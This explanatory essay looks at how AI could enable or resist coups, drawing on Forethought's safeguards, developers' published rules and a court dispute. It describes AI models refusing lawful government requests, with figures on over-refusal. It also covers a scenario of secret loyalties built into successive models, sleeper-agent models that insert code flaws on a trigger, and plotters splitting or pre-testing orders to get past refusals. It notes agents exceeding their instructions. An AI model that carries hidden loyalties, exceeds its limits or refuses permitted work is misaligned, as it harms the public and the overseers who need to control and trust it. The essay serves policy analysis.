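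AI companies are also trying to automate their own engineering and research. Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive has replaced his researchers with AI that obeys only him. Without any employee ever finding out, he has it build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which pass it on to their successors, until a model with this loyalty is running military equipment.

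A plan like this would be riskier if it needed human engineers, because any of them could expose it. If ten engineers had to know and each independently had a one in five chance of reporting it, the chance that all kept quiet would be about 11 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for two engineers. Automating AI research could therefore remove this check even if no employee were dismissed for disloyalty.

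### Rules against helping with a coup

Some of the rules that AI developers publish for their models' behavior cover seizures of power. Anthropic's constitution, the document it uses to shape Claude's conduct, addresses them most directly. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic writes that people who grab power illegitimately have traditionally needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands". It wants Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

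The constitution also absolutely bans helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. An ordinary coup in one country might not be extreme enough for the ban to apply. Claude would then have to judge whether the attempt was legitimate by considering whether those involved used a fair process, remained accountable to courts and elections, and acted openly.

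Kapp would fail these tests at once. Yoon's case is harder, because he announced martial law on television and cited a power that the constitution gave him. An AI system that received his orders at 10:30 p.m. might reasonably have obeyed them, but it would have had good grounds to stop by 11 p.m., when his decree banned the National Assembly's activities.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is less specific about coups. In the 2025 version, OpenAI rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. Most coups would involve at least one of these.

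Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a legal standard instead in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break the law whoever gives the order, especially if those agents do government work. This is meant to prevent "AI henchmen", agents that stay loyal to their principal even when told to break the law. A law-following system would not have to decide what makes power legitimate, but it would still need to know whose reading of the law to accept when a president and a parliament disagreed.

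There is little evidence on whether models would follow these rules in a real coup. Testers can ask a model to help overthrow a government, but plotters would probably divide the work into requests that look harmless, such as requests for a duty roster, a list of addresses and a plan for closing roads.

Tests can also miss behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. Forethought cites experiments with "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a certain signal appears. In the best-known experiment, from 2024, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

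AI agents also sometimes exceeded their instructions in 2026. If developers cannot keep an agent within the limits of an ordinary task, they cannot count on it to follow a rule about coups.

### Who controls the rules

Even a model that follows its rules perfectly is only as trustworthy as the people who write them. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Kapp could not retrain officials who refused to help him, such as Arnold Brecht, but a government could demand a model without the rule, train its own, or download a freely available one and retrain it. This would be difficult in the middle of a coup, though a president planning a self-coup might have years to prepare.

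Copies of a model also tend to respond alike. Plotters could test orders privately on one copy until they found wording it would follow, then send the same wording to all the others. A colonel cannot test orders on his regiment this way, and if he tries, some soldiers may report him.

A model that refuses may offer less protection than a loyal general. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should object openly and decline to take part, but should not deceive the people in charge of it, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. In a coup, Claude would therefore be like a commander who abstains. The plotters would lose its help but could switch to another model. Anthropic has a good reason for this limit, since an AI that fought people whenever it judged them illegitimate could be more dangerous than the coup.

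A system that can disobey a usurper may also disobey a lawful government. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no evidence of malice. The appeals court nevertheless treated such refusals as support for the department's case. It also accepted that the department reasonably feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

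Wrongful refusals matter a great deal because coups are so rare. Suppose a system refuses 95 per cent of coup orders and 1 per cent of lawful ones. If it receives 100,000 orders, one of which is part of a coup, it will probably refuse that one, but it will also refuse about 1,000 lawful orders. Officials would see the refusal rule almost entirely as a fault, and would have a respectable reason to remove it long before anyone attempted a coup.

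A narrower rule that applied only to orders such as arresting legislators or using force against crowds would cause fewer problems. It might cover 200 of the 100,000 orders, and at the same error rate the system would wrongly refuse about two. The system could also send any refused order to a judge or a second official for a quick decision, which would give the final veto back to a person.

### Forethought's safeguards

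Forethought does not expect any single safeguard to be enough. Besides the shared approval of weapons orders and the off-switches that it recommends for armies, it wants AI developers to do the following:

- put rules against assisting coups into their models' published specifications and their government contracts, and let several independent groups try to make the models break them
- check the models, their training data and the training code for secret loyalties
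- protect their systems even from their own senior executives
- share information about what their models can do, and give several independent parties access to the most capable ones

It recommends that governments require all this by law or as a condition of buying AI, and that they build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. It also recommends that they ensure no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup, and that they avoid concentrating AI development in one national project unless other risks make it necessary.

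Giving several parties access to equally good AI models would help people who wanted to resist a coup. If a president's staff used AI to look for gaps in the constitution, opposition parties and courts could use their own models to find the same gaps and close them. If only the president had such a model, they might not notice the gaps until he used them.

The dispute with Anthropic shows how hard the contract rules would be to keep. The Pentagon excluded the company over two limits close to those Forethought recommends. Forethought hopes technical enforcement would make such terms harder for a leader to remove. But the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion partly because Anthropic could build its restrictions into the model. Under this ruling, better enforcement could give the Pentagon a stronger reason to choose another supplier.

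Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards before attempting a coup, but argues that he could not remove all of them alone, that well-justified ones would be harder to remove, and that leaders may never consider a coup unless they see an opportunity. The last point seems strongest to me, since Bolsonaro consulted his commanders before acting and gave up when he did not get the support he needed.

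The safeguards would also be harder to remove if the executive did not control them. Congress could write the shared approval of weapons orders into law, so that a defence secretary could not remove it by insisting on new contract terms. It could also give an independent body the right to inspect the models. The inspectors would need access to the version the military uses, because a specialised model might help with a coup even if the public one refuses.
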